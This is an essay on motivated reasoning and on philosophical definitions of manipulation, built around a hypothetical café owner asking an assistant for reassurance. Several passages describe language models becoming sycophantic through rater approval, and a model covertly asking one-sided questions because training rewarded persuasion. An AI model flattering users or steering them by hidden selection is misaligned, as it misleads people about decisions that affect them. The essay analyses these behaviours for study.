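# When AI Helps People with Motivated Reasoning and When It Manipulates Them

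## What motivated reasoning is and why it is hard to help with

Motivated reasoning occurs when a person's wish to reach a certain conclusion shapes how they seek, remember or judge evidence. A smoker who finds the health warnings unconvincing may be doing it, or a voter who excuses one politician for behavior they condemn in another. Francis Bacon described the habit in 1620, and psychologists have argued for decades about how it works and how common it is.

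People now bring this kind of reasoning to AI assistants. An assistant can help a person see how the wish affects their judgment of the evidence, leave the matter alone, or exploit the wish. Helping and exploiting can be hard to tell apart, because both can involve warmth, tact and a good sense of what the person wants to hear.

Suppose Dana has put $60,000 of savings into a café that loses $3,000 a month, and she asks an assistant to confirm that it will turn around. Some cafés do turn around, so the request is not absurd, and it doesn't prove that she is reasoning badly. But with her savings at stake, she has a strong reason to want the answer to be yes.

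The assistant is a language model, a large neural network that has learned from a huge quantity of text to predict which words come next. It writes replies by making these predictions one after another. Its developer trains it further by having people compare alternative replies and making the kind they prefer more likely. This favours clear and useful answers, but it can also favour agreement, since raters often like replies that agree with them. Researchers call the resulting fault sycophancy.

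### Wanting a conclusion and having to justify it

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. It defines motivation as any preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and distinguishes two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while people with a directional goal want a particular one. Experimenters create accuracy goals by making mistakes more consequential, for instance by telling participants that they will have to justify their judgments to others. These participants usually think in more complex ways and make fewer of the common errors. People with a directional goal use the beliefs and rules of inference that seem most likely to produce the answer they want.

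A person can have both goals at once. Dana wants the café to survive, and she also wants to be right about whether it will, because being wrong costs her $3,000 a month.

Kunda's second claim is that people cannot believe whatever they like. They have to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't, they give up the conclusion, often unhappily. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, researchers persuaded some students that extraversion helps a person succeed and others that introversion does. Both extraverts and introverts shifted their view of themselves towards the trait they had heard praised, but their memories limited the shift, and the extraverts still rated themselves as much more extraverted than the introverts did.

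So Dana can tell herself that new cafés often lose money at first, but not that the café makes a profit. The argument about new cafés is reasonable and may even be right. The arguments she can find partly determine what she can believe, so an assistant that writes plausible arguments on request could weaken the main limit that Kunda describes.

### Where the wish gets in

Wanting something to be true can affect what a person chooses to read, what they recall, and how hard they test what they find. The evidence for these three effects is uneven. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews all of them.

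On average, people prefer to read information that suits them, but the effect varies a great deal between studies, and people also seek out the other side in order to explain it away. Dana might read only about cafés that recovered, or she might read about cafés that failed and look for ways in which hers is different. We therefore couldn't tell from her reading list which kind of reasoner she is.

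Selective memory also helps people reach the conclusions they want, but its effect is weaker. In another experiment that Kunda reviews, students who had just learned that introversion was desirable recalled more introverted memories of themselves, and recalled them sooner. However, a meta-analysis of selective memory found only a small overall effect, and Hutmacher and colleagues report newer work in which selective memory often plays no prominent role.

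The clearest evidence of motivated reasoning concerns how people test claims. According to Dawson, Gilovich and Regan's *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, people ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they don't. They can nearly always find some support for a welcome claim, and they can usually find a reason to reject an unwelcome one because nearly every body of evidence has a flaw.

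In one study, 44 Cornell students tried a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Each student first filled in a questionnaire and learned that they were high or low in "emotional lability", roughly how strong and changeable their emotions are. They then tested a rule that everyone in a certain sample who was high in lability (or low, for other students) had died early. Four cards stood for four people from the sample, with lability on one side and early or late death on the other, and the students chose which two to turn over. The right choice is the card showing the lability level in the rule and the card showing a late death, because only a person with that level who died late could break the rule. For 24 of the students, the rule linked early death to their own type, and 11 of them (46%) chose correctly, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

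In this small sample, wanting a particular answer made people reason *better*, because they looked for the counterexample they would otherwise have missed. Motivated reasoning is a problem because people apply this care to bad news and relax it for good news.

The most famous experiment in the field shows the same unevenness. In 1979 Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked out 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and the other that they do not, together with criticisms of each. The students then rated how well the researchers had done each study, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the results. Supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters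 reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it.

Many people remember the second result, that evidence drives people apart, but it is the one that has held up badly. When Guess and Coppock reran the procedure with 118 people online, each camp again favoured the study that suited it, by margins close to those of 1979. Both camps also said again that they had moved further apart, by 2.6 points for supporters and 3.1 for opponents, which was more than the Stanford students had reported. Guess and Coppock object that every student in 1979 saw the same mixture of evidence, so there was no control group to show what the evidence itself had done. When they randomly assigned people to different doses of evidence, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence. Their main article, *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash*,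 reports three survey experiments with no sign of people hardening against unwelcome information. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that polarization after mixed evidence is real but infrequent. People therefore judge unwelcome evidence harshly but usually still move a little because of it.

### The rival explanation

Critics in the 1970s made a more basic objection: perhaps wishes have nothing to do with it. People who start from different beliefs *should* react differently to the same evidence. Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief, can be put like this:

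new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the belief is true, divided by how probable it is if the belief is false. Suppose Dana gives the café an 80% chance of recovering, or odds of 4 to 1. The café then has a bad month, which is three times as likely if it will fail as if it will recover. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/3, and her odds drop to 4 to 3, or about 57%. A friend who started at 30% makes the same correction and ends at about 13%. Both have updated correctly, but Dana still thinks recovery is more likely than not, and to her friend she will look like someone who refuses to face facts.

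Prior beliefs also help people judge whom to trust. If someone has good reason to hold a view, a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to contain a mistake, so it makes sense to look for one. By this reasoning, some of the students in 1979 were behaving sensibly. Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) recommends treating confirmation bias as a normal form of reasoning and asking when it fails.

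Kunda granted that prior beliefs could explain many of the findings, but doubted that they could explain them all. In one of Kunda's studies, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risk as serious. Consumption made no difference among men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine, so the women's doubts depended on how much they stood to lose.

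The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how political identity affects the way people interpret evidence, describes politically motivated reasoning in Bayesian terms, as people adjusting the likelihood ratio (how strongly they take evidence to favor one hypothesis over another) to fit their politics. Unlike a theory based on prior beliefs alone, this account predicts partisan disagreement even about new issues on which nobody yet has a meaningful prior belief.

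It is hard to separate the effects of wishes and prior beliefs in an experiment, because people mostly believe what they would like to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual designs often cannot show that motivation caused the result, even with random assignment. In an experiment by Coulson and co-workers, participants rated arguments according to the views they already held, as motivated reasoning predicts, but then changed their opinions much as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate the two more directly by asking people what they believed about a policy and, separately, what they wanted, and by having some of them judge a study's methods without seeing its results. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. That is probably true in general,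 but it helps little with a single case. Dana's optimism might come from dread of losing her savings or from having watched the morning queue get longer, and a few typed messages may not show which.

### What remains unsettled

Hutmacher and colleagues think the effect is robust, but they list three things researchers still do not know about it. Each affects what it would mean to help Dana.

Researchers disagree about what triggers motivated reasoning. Kunda thought any preference could, even a wish to save effort. Others think a person's sense of who they are is always involved. On this view, a coffee drinker who disputes a health warning is defending their identity as a coffee drinker more than their next cup. If that is right, Dana may be protecting her idea of herself as someone who runs a café, and a helper who talks only about the $60,000 will miss why she holds on to the belief.

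A wish might change how people reason, by leading them to choose a more convenient comparison or rule, or it might only change how much they reason. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and do more to refute them, which is consistent with a change in amount. The evidence on whether more thinking helps is mixed. Some studies link open-minded, careful thinking to less bias, but in others, able people used their ability to produce better rationalizations.

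The Bayesians' question of whether a given bias comes from a wish at all remains open. It is tied to a dispute about what unbiased reasoning would look like, which Hutmacher and colleagues say experiments cannot settle. Some hold that people should judge evidence the same way whether or not it fits what they already think, while others hold that extra suspicion of surprising evidence is rational if the earlier beliefs were well founded. Some researchers add that some unwarranted confidence is useful because it keeps people going through difficulty.

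### The helper's difficulty

The obvious way to help Dana is to tell her plainly that the figures look bad, but that could make her hold her view more strongly. Velez and Liu (2024) tested this risk in *Confronting Core Issues* by having GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, write arguments against the political position each participant cared about most. In one experiment, people who read a passionate but civil rebuttal held their position about half a point less strongly on a seven-point scale than people who read an unrelated text, though they felt no less certain of it. In the next experiment, the researchers instructed the model to be emotionally charged and to attack directly what the person had said, and these participants became more extreme. A further experiment compared the two styles, and only the harsh one hardened people's views.

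So contempt seems to make people defensive much more reliably than disagreement does. But the experiments used single paragraphs about politics, and nobody in them had their savings at stake. A person in Dana's position might take even a polite account of her losses as criticism of her judgment.

A gentler approach would deal with that feeling first, and research gives some reason to expect this to work. Kunda's review describes many studies of people who freely do something that makes them look foolish, then adjust their attitudes until it looks reasonable. Steele and Liu found that this adjustment disappears when people get some other way to feel good about themselves. An assistant might therefore tell Dana, truthfully, that starting a business took courage and skill, which might make the accounts easier for her to look at.

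But her courage is not evidence about whether the café will recover. If the reassurance changes her mind, that is partly because it changes how she feels, and a lender who wanted to sell her a second loan could begin with the same reassurance.

Appealing to Dana's wish to be right looks cleaner, and incentives for accuracy do reduce motivated reasoning somewhat. But timing may matter. In experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda describes, warning people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if the warning came before they saw the information. Dana has known her figures for months, so the appeal may come too late.

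Unlike someone who goes to a counsellor, Dana has also not agreed to talk about how she thinks. She asked for confirmation, and an assistant that tries to correct her reasoning, however gently, changes the subject without asking her. Giving her that confirmation would influence her too, because a confident forecast of recovery is the sort of justification that a person in her position is looking for.

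## What makes an influence manipulative

A friend of Dana's and a lender who wants to sell her a second loan could open with the same kind words, but most people would say that only the lender was manipulating her. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. They usually place manipulation somewhere in the wide range between rational persuasion, which offers evidence and argument that a person can inspect and reject, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) lists ten tactics commonly called manipulation, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips, nagging and making someone doubt her own judgment, but finds no agreed definition that covers them all.

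To compare the definitions, suppose that the friend has seen the café's accounts. He sincerely believes that it will fail, and he wants Dana to close it. She has two children, and she has told him that the mornings are getting busier but that she lies awake over the rent. He might write back in one of four ways:

- In reply A he gives the figures alone. The café loses $3,000 a month, so at this rate it will lose another $36,000 over the next year.
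- In reply B he gives the same figures after a warm acknowledgement of her effort. He says that opening a café took courage and that he has seen how hard she works, and he means it.
- In reply C he appeals to guilt. He asks how she will explain to her children that she spent their future on a coffee shop, and says that a good mother would have closed it by now.
- In reply D he asks questions that pick up only her doubts. He asks what worries her about the rent, when she first thought the café might fail, and what she would do if the landlord lost patience. He never asks about the mornings.

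The writer is a person for now, because several definitions of manipulation depend on the influencer's beliefs or desires, which are easier to stipulate for a friend than for a language model.

### Getting around a person's reason

Everyday manipulators rely on their victims to think, which is a problem for the common idea that manipulation bypasses reason. Dana would think hard about her children after reading the guilt appeal, so if the idea is taken literally, her friend would not have manipulated her. The literal idea does fit a subliminal advertisement that makes people buy a drink without thinking, if such advertisements worked as people imagine.

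The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote, more loosely, that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". If every non-rational influence perverts a decision, this definition covers far too much. It includes graphic pictures of what smoking does to the lungs, a request to imagine being the target of an unkind act, and a good suit at a job interview. It also includes the kind reply, because Dana's courage is no evidence about the café. We could exclude these cases by treating fitting emotions as part of reasoning, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we would still need a way to identify which emotional appeals are manipulative, which is what the definition was supposed to provide.

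A better version is that an influence is manipulative if it makes a person's deliberation worse. Jason Hanna defines at least some manipulation as the intentional use of non-rational means that worsen deliberation. Massimo Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits the victim's ability to respond to reasons, so that she fails to do what she has reason to do, or does it for the wrong reason. On this version, the figures and the kind reply are both acceptable. The guilt appeal is manipulative because it gets Dana to decide whether she is a good mother when she needs to decide whether the café can cover its costs. The one-sided questions are also manipulative because they lead her to weigh only half of her evidence.

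It is hard to say which reasons count. If the café really is going to fail, guilt pushes Dana to close it, which she has good financial reason to do. Renzo can reply that she would be closing it for the wrong reason, but someone who thinks only about her bank balance would see nothing wrong.

### Influence that stays hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats concealment as central to manipulation. It defines manipulating someone as intentionally and covertly influencing her decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it, even if she tried to work out what was affecting her. This explains why people who later learn they were manipulated feel "played".

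Their best cases come from advertising. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt stressed, useless or like a failure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. A company that did so would meet every part of the definition, because it would be exploiting a weakness that the teenagers did not know it could detect.

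The one-sided questions (D) also fit. Dana can see each question, but to notice that they are one-sided, she would have to review the whole conversation and work out what was missing. The guilt appeal does not fit, because she can clearly see what her friend is doing.

Critics have built counterexamples around this awkward result. In a case by Anne Barnhill, a father named Mike thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter Janice to visit. All weekend he tells her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. In a case by Moti Gorin, Adams wants a promotion that might go to Wilson, a recovering alcoholic. Adams drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding his reason. She relapses and loses the promotion.

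Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, uses both cases and adds an argument that does not depend on intuitions about them. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Whether a salesman is manipulative would then depend on how alert his customer is, and a customer who fails to notice would seem to share the blame.

Susser and colleagues give a partial answer. They say that someone who tries and fails to hide a guilt trip has attempted manipulation without succeeding, so a salesman is still at fault when the customer sees through him. But this doesn't address Wilson's case, because Adams never tried to hide anything.

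### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A person's beliefs should be true, and she should attend to the ones that bear on her situation. Her desires should match what she thinks she has reason to do. Her emotions should suit the facts and draw her attention to things in proportion to their importance. On Noggle's account, to manipulate someone is to try to make her fall further short of these ideals.

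Shakespeare's Iago is the classic example. He uses hints and loaded questions to get Othello to treat a misplaced handkerchief as evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Noggle also describes Jack and Jill, a couple deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, because he expects her to give in if she is anxious. Her anxiety is reasonable, but it is irrelevant to which family they should visit.

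Dana's guilt is harder to judge than Jill's anxiety. Her children do have a stake in $60,000 of family savings, so some worry on their behalf is appropriate. If the guilt appeal is manipulative, it is because the line about a good mother encourages far more guilt than the facts support.

For Noggle, whether an influence is manipulative depends on how much guilt the influencer thinks the facts support. He models manipulation on lying. A person lies when he asserts what he does not believe, even if it turns out to be true, and he manipulates when he pushes someone away from what he himself takes to be the right state of mind. So if Dana's friend sincerely thinks she should feel terrible, he may be cruel, but he is not manipulating her. Noggle accepts the same result for a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear, and says that the racist's behaviour may be even worse than manipulation. The father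 in Barnhill's case would not be manipulating Janice either, since he thinks she ought to feel extremely guilty.

Barnhill's own 2014 definition says that manipulation is directly influencing someone so that she falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest, or probably not in the present context. The definition doesn't depend on the influencer's opinion, so Janice's father manipulates her if her guilt is excessive, whatever he thinks of it.

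Manipulation that benefits the person manipulated is a problem for Barnhill's definition. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend inflates her fear or guilt to stop her. She is better off, but many people would still say that he manipulated her. Barnhill can agree by pointing to the word "typically", since inflated fear or guilt usually harms the person who feels it. But the verdict then depends on how broadly we describe the feeling, because a narrower description, such as "fear of a violent man", picks out a feeling that is usually good for people.

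### Pressure and indifference

None of this easily accounts for a teenager who nags for a new phone, since he creates no false belief and the parent's irritation is entirely appropriate. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) discuss a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient remains unconvinced but takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Faden, Beauchamp and King treat such cases as manipulation by pressure, in which the influencer attaches a penalty to refusal, though not one large enough to amount to coercion. Iago manipulates Othello without pressuring him, so most people who write about pressure present it as only one kind of manipulation.

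In 2025 Noggle tried to unify pressure and trickery as ways of causing a mistake. A tricked person's mistake is a faulty belief or feeling, while a pressured person's mistake is acting against her own better judgment, as when a parent buys her nagging teenager a phone while thinking she shouldn't. But another parent might reasonably decide that a quiet house is worth buying the phone for. She has made no mistake, yet the teenager still seems to have manipulated her.

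Klenk offers a different way to unite the cases, by looking at how the influencer chose his method. On his view, someone manipulates another person if he aims to get her to do, think or feel something by a certain method and disregards whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for it. He would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons, though he need not be conscious of this attitude. Klenk first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he concedes that the word suggests someone lazy, when many manipulators plan very carefully while being indifferent to whether the other person comes to see a reason.

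The account works well for apps. To judge whether a meditation app's reminders are manipulative, we ask whether the designers would have sent them even if the reminders gave users no reason to meditate. The account also explains what is wrong with Adams, who does not care whether Wilson has any reason to drink. Its weakness is that it counts too many people as manipulators, including a parent who distracts a toddler from a tantrum and many salespeople. Klenk accepts this because he does not use "manipulation" as a criticism, and he treats whether a given case of it is wrong as a separate question.

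The table shows whether each reply is manipulative on each account.

| Account | A: figures | B: figures with warmth | C: guilt | D: one-sided questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes deliberation worse | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden influence | No | No, if Dana can easily see why he is being kind | No | Yes |
| Attempt to lead astray, by the influencer's standards | No | No | Only if he thinks so much guilt is unwarranted | Only if he thinks the busier mornings deserve attention |
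| Falling short of ideals, against her interest | No | No | Yes, if the guilt is excessive | Yes |
| Indifference to showing reasons | No, if he chose the figures to inform her | Depends on why he praised her | Yes, if he would have used guilt regardless | Yes, if he chose the questions only to move her |
| Pressure short of coercion | No | No | Yes | No |

The guilt appeal is not manipulation on the hidden-influence account, though most people would probably pick it as the clearest case of the four. The one-sided questions are more troubling in practice. They are, or can be, manipulative on every account except the pressure account, but someone who checked the conversation one sentence at a time would find nothing wrong, because each question is fair and every answer is Dana's own.

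Giving plain figures can also be manipulative. If the friend knows that morning sales have doubled since spring and leaves that out, he is doing with numbers what he does with questions in reply D. This is why Noggle counts deliberately omitting relevant information as manipulation.

Cohen (2025) concludes from the variety of cases that looking for a single definition is a mistake. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, held together by the image of operating a person like a machine. An influence is more manipulative the more it shows certain features, such as exploiting a vulnerability, lacking transparency, having effects the person does not want, or departing from what people expect in the situation. No single feature is essential, and there is no sharp line between manipulation and other influence. This account fits the table better than any single row does. It also means that calling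 a reply manipulative is not very informative until we say which feature we object to. In the guilt appeal, we object to guilt out of proportion to the facts, and in the one-sided questions, to a selection that Dana cannot see.

### When a non-rational route leads to better reasoning

Whether the kind reply is manipulative is less clear than the table suggests. Research on reassurance gives some reason to hope that Dana would stop defending herself, read the figures properly, and ask whether the busier mornings could close the gap. She would then be reasoning better than before, even though the praise gave her no information about the café's prospects and so influenced her by a non-rational route.

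He was manipulative if every non-rational influence is manipulation, but we have already seen how much else that view would condemn. He was also manipulative according to Cohen, who thinks that quelling someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go more smoothly is manipulation, but harmless.

For Susser and colleagues, whether the praise manipulated Dana depends on whether she could easily see what it was for. They argue that nutrition labels are not manipulative, because they are open and encourage people to slow down and think. Putting salads at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is manipulative, even though people eat better as a result, because it works outside their awareness and uses a bias. Most adults know that friends soften bad news, so the kind reply is closer to the label. Praise that a system had adjusted to Dana's insecurities without her knowledge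 would be closer to the salads.

Klenk thinks that people with good intentions can still manipulate others. Many parents, and many designers who set up choices for people's own good, care a great deal whether people have reasons to do what they steer them towards. But they manipulate people if they choose a method because it works and ignore whether it helps people see those reasons. Dana's friend did not manipulate her if he praised her so that she could take in the figures. If he would have been just as happy for the praise to make her close the café without looking at them, he manipulated her, even if she did look.

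Noggle gives the strongest defence of the kind reply. He imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves, and a psychologist who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with what the patient believes she has reason to do. He calls this "non-rational counselling". A manipulator could use the same techniques, so no list of forbidden techniques could separate counselling from manipulation. The difference depends on the direction in which the influencer is trying to move the person.

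Noggle is right that the technique alone does not settle whether an influence is manipulative. But people who are sure of themselves can pass his test very easily, as the one-sided questions show. Suppose the friend thinks that Dana already dwells on the busy mornings and ignores everything else. He asks only about her doubts to bring her attention closer to where he thinks it should be, so on Noggle's account he is now counselling her. Klenk need not object either, because the questions point her to real reasons. The only remaining ground for calling the questions manipulative is the friend's concealment.

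That seems too lenient, because "reasoning better" can mean two different things. The kind reply, if it works, makes Dana better at weighing evidence. The one-sided questions may bring her conclusion closer to the truth without making her any better at weighing evidence, because her friend has added a bias to cancel hers. If the mornings keep getting busier, Dana can notice and change her mind if she read the accounts calmly, but she may not if she spent an hour rehearsing her fears.

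A hidden correction also has to be the right size, and her friend is guessing at the size because he cannot be sure how much of her optimism is wishful. If he guesses wrong, she cannot correct him, because she does not know he is adjusting for anything. He could easily fix this by saying that she has told him what is going well and asking whether they could talk about what worries her. He would ask the same questions, but she could tell him that he had forgotten the mornings.

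False praise is a harder case. If he tells Dana she has a brilliant head for business without believing it, he may calm her enough to read the accounts. But he has also given her a false belief that bears on what she is trying to judge, which is whether the café can recover. On Noggle's account, the reply is manipulative even if she decides well. The kind reply avoids this only because what he says is true and about her effort.

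### Whether manipulation needs an intention

In the accounts so far, the influencer is a person with beliefs and aims. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, asks whether these accounts still apply when the influencer is not. In Graff's example, Alice scrolls through a social media feed full of friends at parties, feels dissatisfied with her own life, and clicks on an advertisement for concert tickets. A learning algorithm arranged the feed that way because people like Alice tend to click after seeing such posts.

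Graff has a good argument for keeping intention in the definition, rather than saying that anything that damages someone's reasoning manipulates her. In Graff's example, Alice is in the same anxious mood when her friend Brandon happens to message her about the same concert. She may decide just as badly, but it would be absurd to accuse Brandon of manipulation, because he knew nothing about her mood.

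If manipulation requires an intention, someone or something must have it, and Graff finds no good candidate. Philosophers dispute whether a company has intentions apart from those of its members, and a company controls its public statements too tightly for those statements to be good evidence of what it intends. Individual employees may not have the intention either, because an organisation can cause a harm that no single person in it foresaw or intended. The claim that algorithms have intentions is highly controversial.

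Other philosophers have tried to loosen the requirement. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough that a person aims to get his way and is reckless about how he does it. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, and Joan seems to be manipulating them although she has no conscious wish to. These arguments help explain manipulation by people, but they still assume that the manipulator has a mind.

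Pepp and co-workers propose that something manipulates people only if its behaviour occurs partly *because* it tends to influence them in the relevant way. Brandon would have sent his message whatever its effect on Alice's judgment, whereas the feed looks as it does because feeds like that get clicks from people like her. Graff thinks this proposal is a step forward but objects that we often cannot explain what a complex neural network does. That is a serious problem for any single output but less serious for a general tendency, because a company that trained its system to maximise clicks at least knows what it rewarded.

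This applies directly to a language model that talks to Dana. Suppose it tells her that the café will surely recover, though nobody at the company wanted to mislead her. If the answer is sycophancy that the model learned from raters' approval, then sycophancy's effect on people is part of the reason it exists, and Pepp's condition holds. Sycophancy can therefore meet a serious condition for manipulation without any intention behind it. Now suppose the model asks Dana only about her doubts. If it does so because training rewarded it for persuading users of its own view, Pepp's condition holds again. If it asked about the rent only because she mentioned the rent last, it is in Brandon's position, although she is left with the same half of her evidence.

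Graff's own proposal, the "autonomy risk view", would cover both versions. It holds that an influence is wrong to some degree if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained from it. Autonomy here requires being able to act for good reasons that fit with one's wider commitments and plans. The fault is a kind of negligence, so it lies with the company that released the system. Graff is neutral on whether to call the influence manipulation. The view is vague, because almost any persuasive system carries some risk, and Graff offers warning signs but no clear threshold.

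Klenk once suspected that machines might be unable to avoid manipulating people, because most of them could not understand causes, let alone reasons. That premise is much less plausible now that models can set out the reasons on both sides of Dana's decision in some detail. His underlying question is still useful, and developers can apply it to training by asking whether a model is rewarded for helping people see reasons or for getting them to agree or come back.

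Researchers who test models have mostly worked around the problem of intention. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) sets out the approach that Google DeepMind used for its Gemini 3 Pro model. The paper's definition of manipulation still requires an influencer who *deliberately* gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason. But the researchers measure how often the model uses manipulative cues, as a proxy for harm in the process, and how far people's beliefs and behaviour change, as a proxy for harm in the outcome. Neither measurement requires knowing what the model intended. A count of cues can pick up an appeal to guilt, but the one-sided questions would be much harder to count because the fault lies in what the model never asked.

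### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Few philosophers think that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, which most people would allow. The debate is about whether manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, even when something else outweighs it. Akbulut and colleagues take a similar view of harm. They argue that manipulation always harms the process by which someone decides, whether or not the outcome is bad. Baron is more permissive. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation, but that it doesn't apply at all in some settings, such as when an actor plays on an audience's emotions or a footballer feints.

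In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects even the presumption that manipulation is wrong. He argues that manipulation doesn't always involve deception, exploitation, disrespect for autonomy or any other single feature that makes acts wrong. He adds that people constantly use mild manipulation as a "social lubricant", to put others at ease or get past awkwardness when reasoning with them would make things worse, and that a good human life would hardly be possible without it.

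Sunstein's *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons for the opposite view. The first, a Kantian one, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare: the manipulator's choice replaces that of the person whose life it affects, and the manipulator probably knows less about that life.

Some of this disagreement is about words. Cohen uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include tactful reassurance, so he finds much of it harmless. If we reserve the word for influence that is wrongful because of how it affects someone's reasoning, most of his friendly examples no longer count. There is still a real disagreement about manipulation that helps. In the case of Tonya and her abusive partner, the friend plausibly does the right thing, but it's also plausible that he should have used an honest method if one would have worked. That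 second judgment makes sense only if the manipulation counted against what he did. Cohen would have to say that the friend had no reason to look for another method unless his particular tactic was deceptive or disrespectful.

Dana's friend can influence her honestly by sending the figures, with or without the kind words, and asking openly about both her hopes and her fears. He would therefore need a strong reason to use guilt or hidden selection, and his confidence that the café will fail is not enough. Sunstein's point about outsiders applies even more strongly to an assistant that has read only a few messages. It can calculate that keeping the café open another six months will cost $18,000, but only Dana knows what that time would be worth to her.

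## When an appeal to emotion helps a person reason

Any honest account of the café's finances will upset Dana, because the figures would frighten anyone who understood them. To keep emotion out of the conversation, an adviser would have to leave out the figures.

An influence is therefore not manipulative just because it stirs an emotion. It also matters whether the emotion fits the facts and whether it leads Dana towards the evidence or away from it.

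### Emotions that fit the facts

Philosophers call an emotion fitting if it accurately represents what it is about. Fear is fitting if there is a danger, and anger is fitting if someone has done wrong. The emotion's strength must also match the situation, so one bad month at the café might justify worry but not terror.

People can encourage an unfitting emotion without lying. In Noggle's example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Some sadness is fitting, but Paul secretly dislikes Mary, so he tries to make Peter angry with her. Guilt can be fitting too, though it looked bad when Dana's friend used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative if she prefers to do something seriously immoral. A man who plans to drive home drunk ought to feel bad about it, and a friend who makes him feel that way helps him see the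 plan accurately.

Whether an emotion fits a situation doesn't depend on whether it is good to feel. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism* gives the example of a sexist joke that is funny even though there are moral reasons not to laugh. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. Helpers can make a similar mistake out of kindness. Dana's fear about the rent keeps her awake and may do her no good, but it fits if she might not be able to pay. Someone who tells her not to worry because worry is bad for her hasn't considered whether she can pay.

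A fitting emotion may also improve a person's reasoning. Monteleone's review of *Emotional Insight* sets out the philosopher Michael Brady's account of how this happens. Brady argues that fear holds my attention on a possible danger after the first alarm, so that I keep looking for facts that show whether the alarm was right. He disagrees with the many philosophers who compare emotions to perceptions and say that feeling afraid gives me a reason to believe I am in danger, just as hearing a B-flat gives me a reason to believe someone is playing one. If I have already seen a lion's teeth and claws, my fear of it is no further evidence that it is dangerous. Similarly, lying awake might get Dana to read the lease and find out how long she has before the landlord can evict her, though it is not evidence that the café will fail.

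Monteleone agrees that emotions often help in this way but doubts that they do it by themselves. When someone honks at a dangerous driver, the driver may get angry to shift the blame, and he can be very ingenious at proving he was in the right. His anger does hold his attention, but on whatever supports the anger. To reason well, he would also need to want the truth, which Kunda calls an accuracy goal. If Monteleone is right, frightening Dana, even with good cause, is risky unless she also has something she can check, such as the lease or the accounts.

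### A fitting emotion at the wrong moment

Suppose Dana can't pay the rent due on Friday and is talking to the lender about a second loan. When she starts to ask how his interest rate compares with the bank's, he replies that her landlord won't wait and asks what she will tell her staff on Saturday if the doors are locked. These fears are reasonable, and they bear on whether she should borrow. But they have nothing to do with whether his rate is fair, and he raises them at that moment because people are more likely to sign when they are frightened.

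This case is harder than Noggle's case of Jack and Jill, because Jill's job is plainly irrelevant to an argument about the holidays. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), Noggle accepts highlighting a true and important fact, as long as it does not become more noticeable than its importance to the decision warrants. The lender could claim that Friday's rent is important to the decision, and he would be right about the decision as a whole, but the rent is not important to the step Dana had reached. We should judge him by that step, because his tactic works by getting her to skip it.

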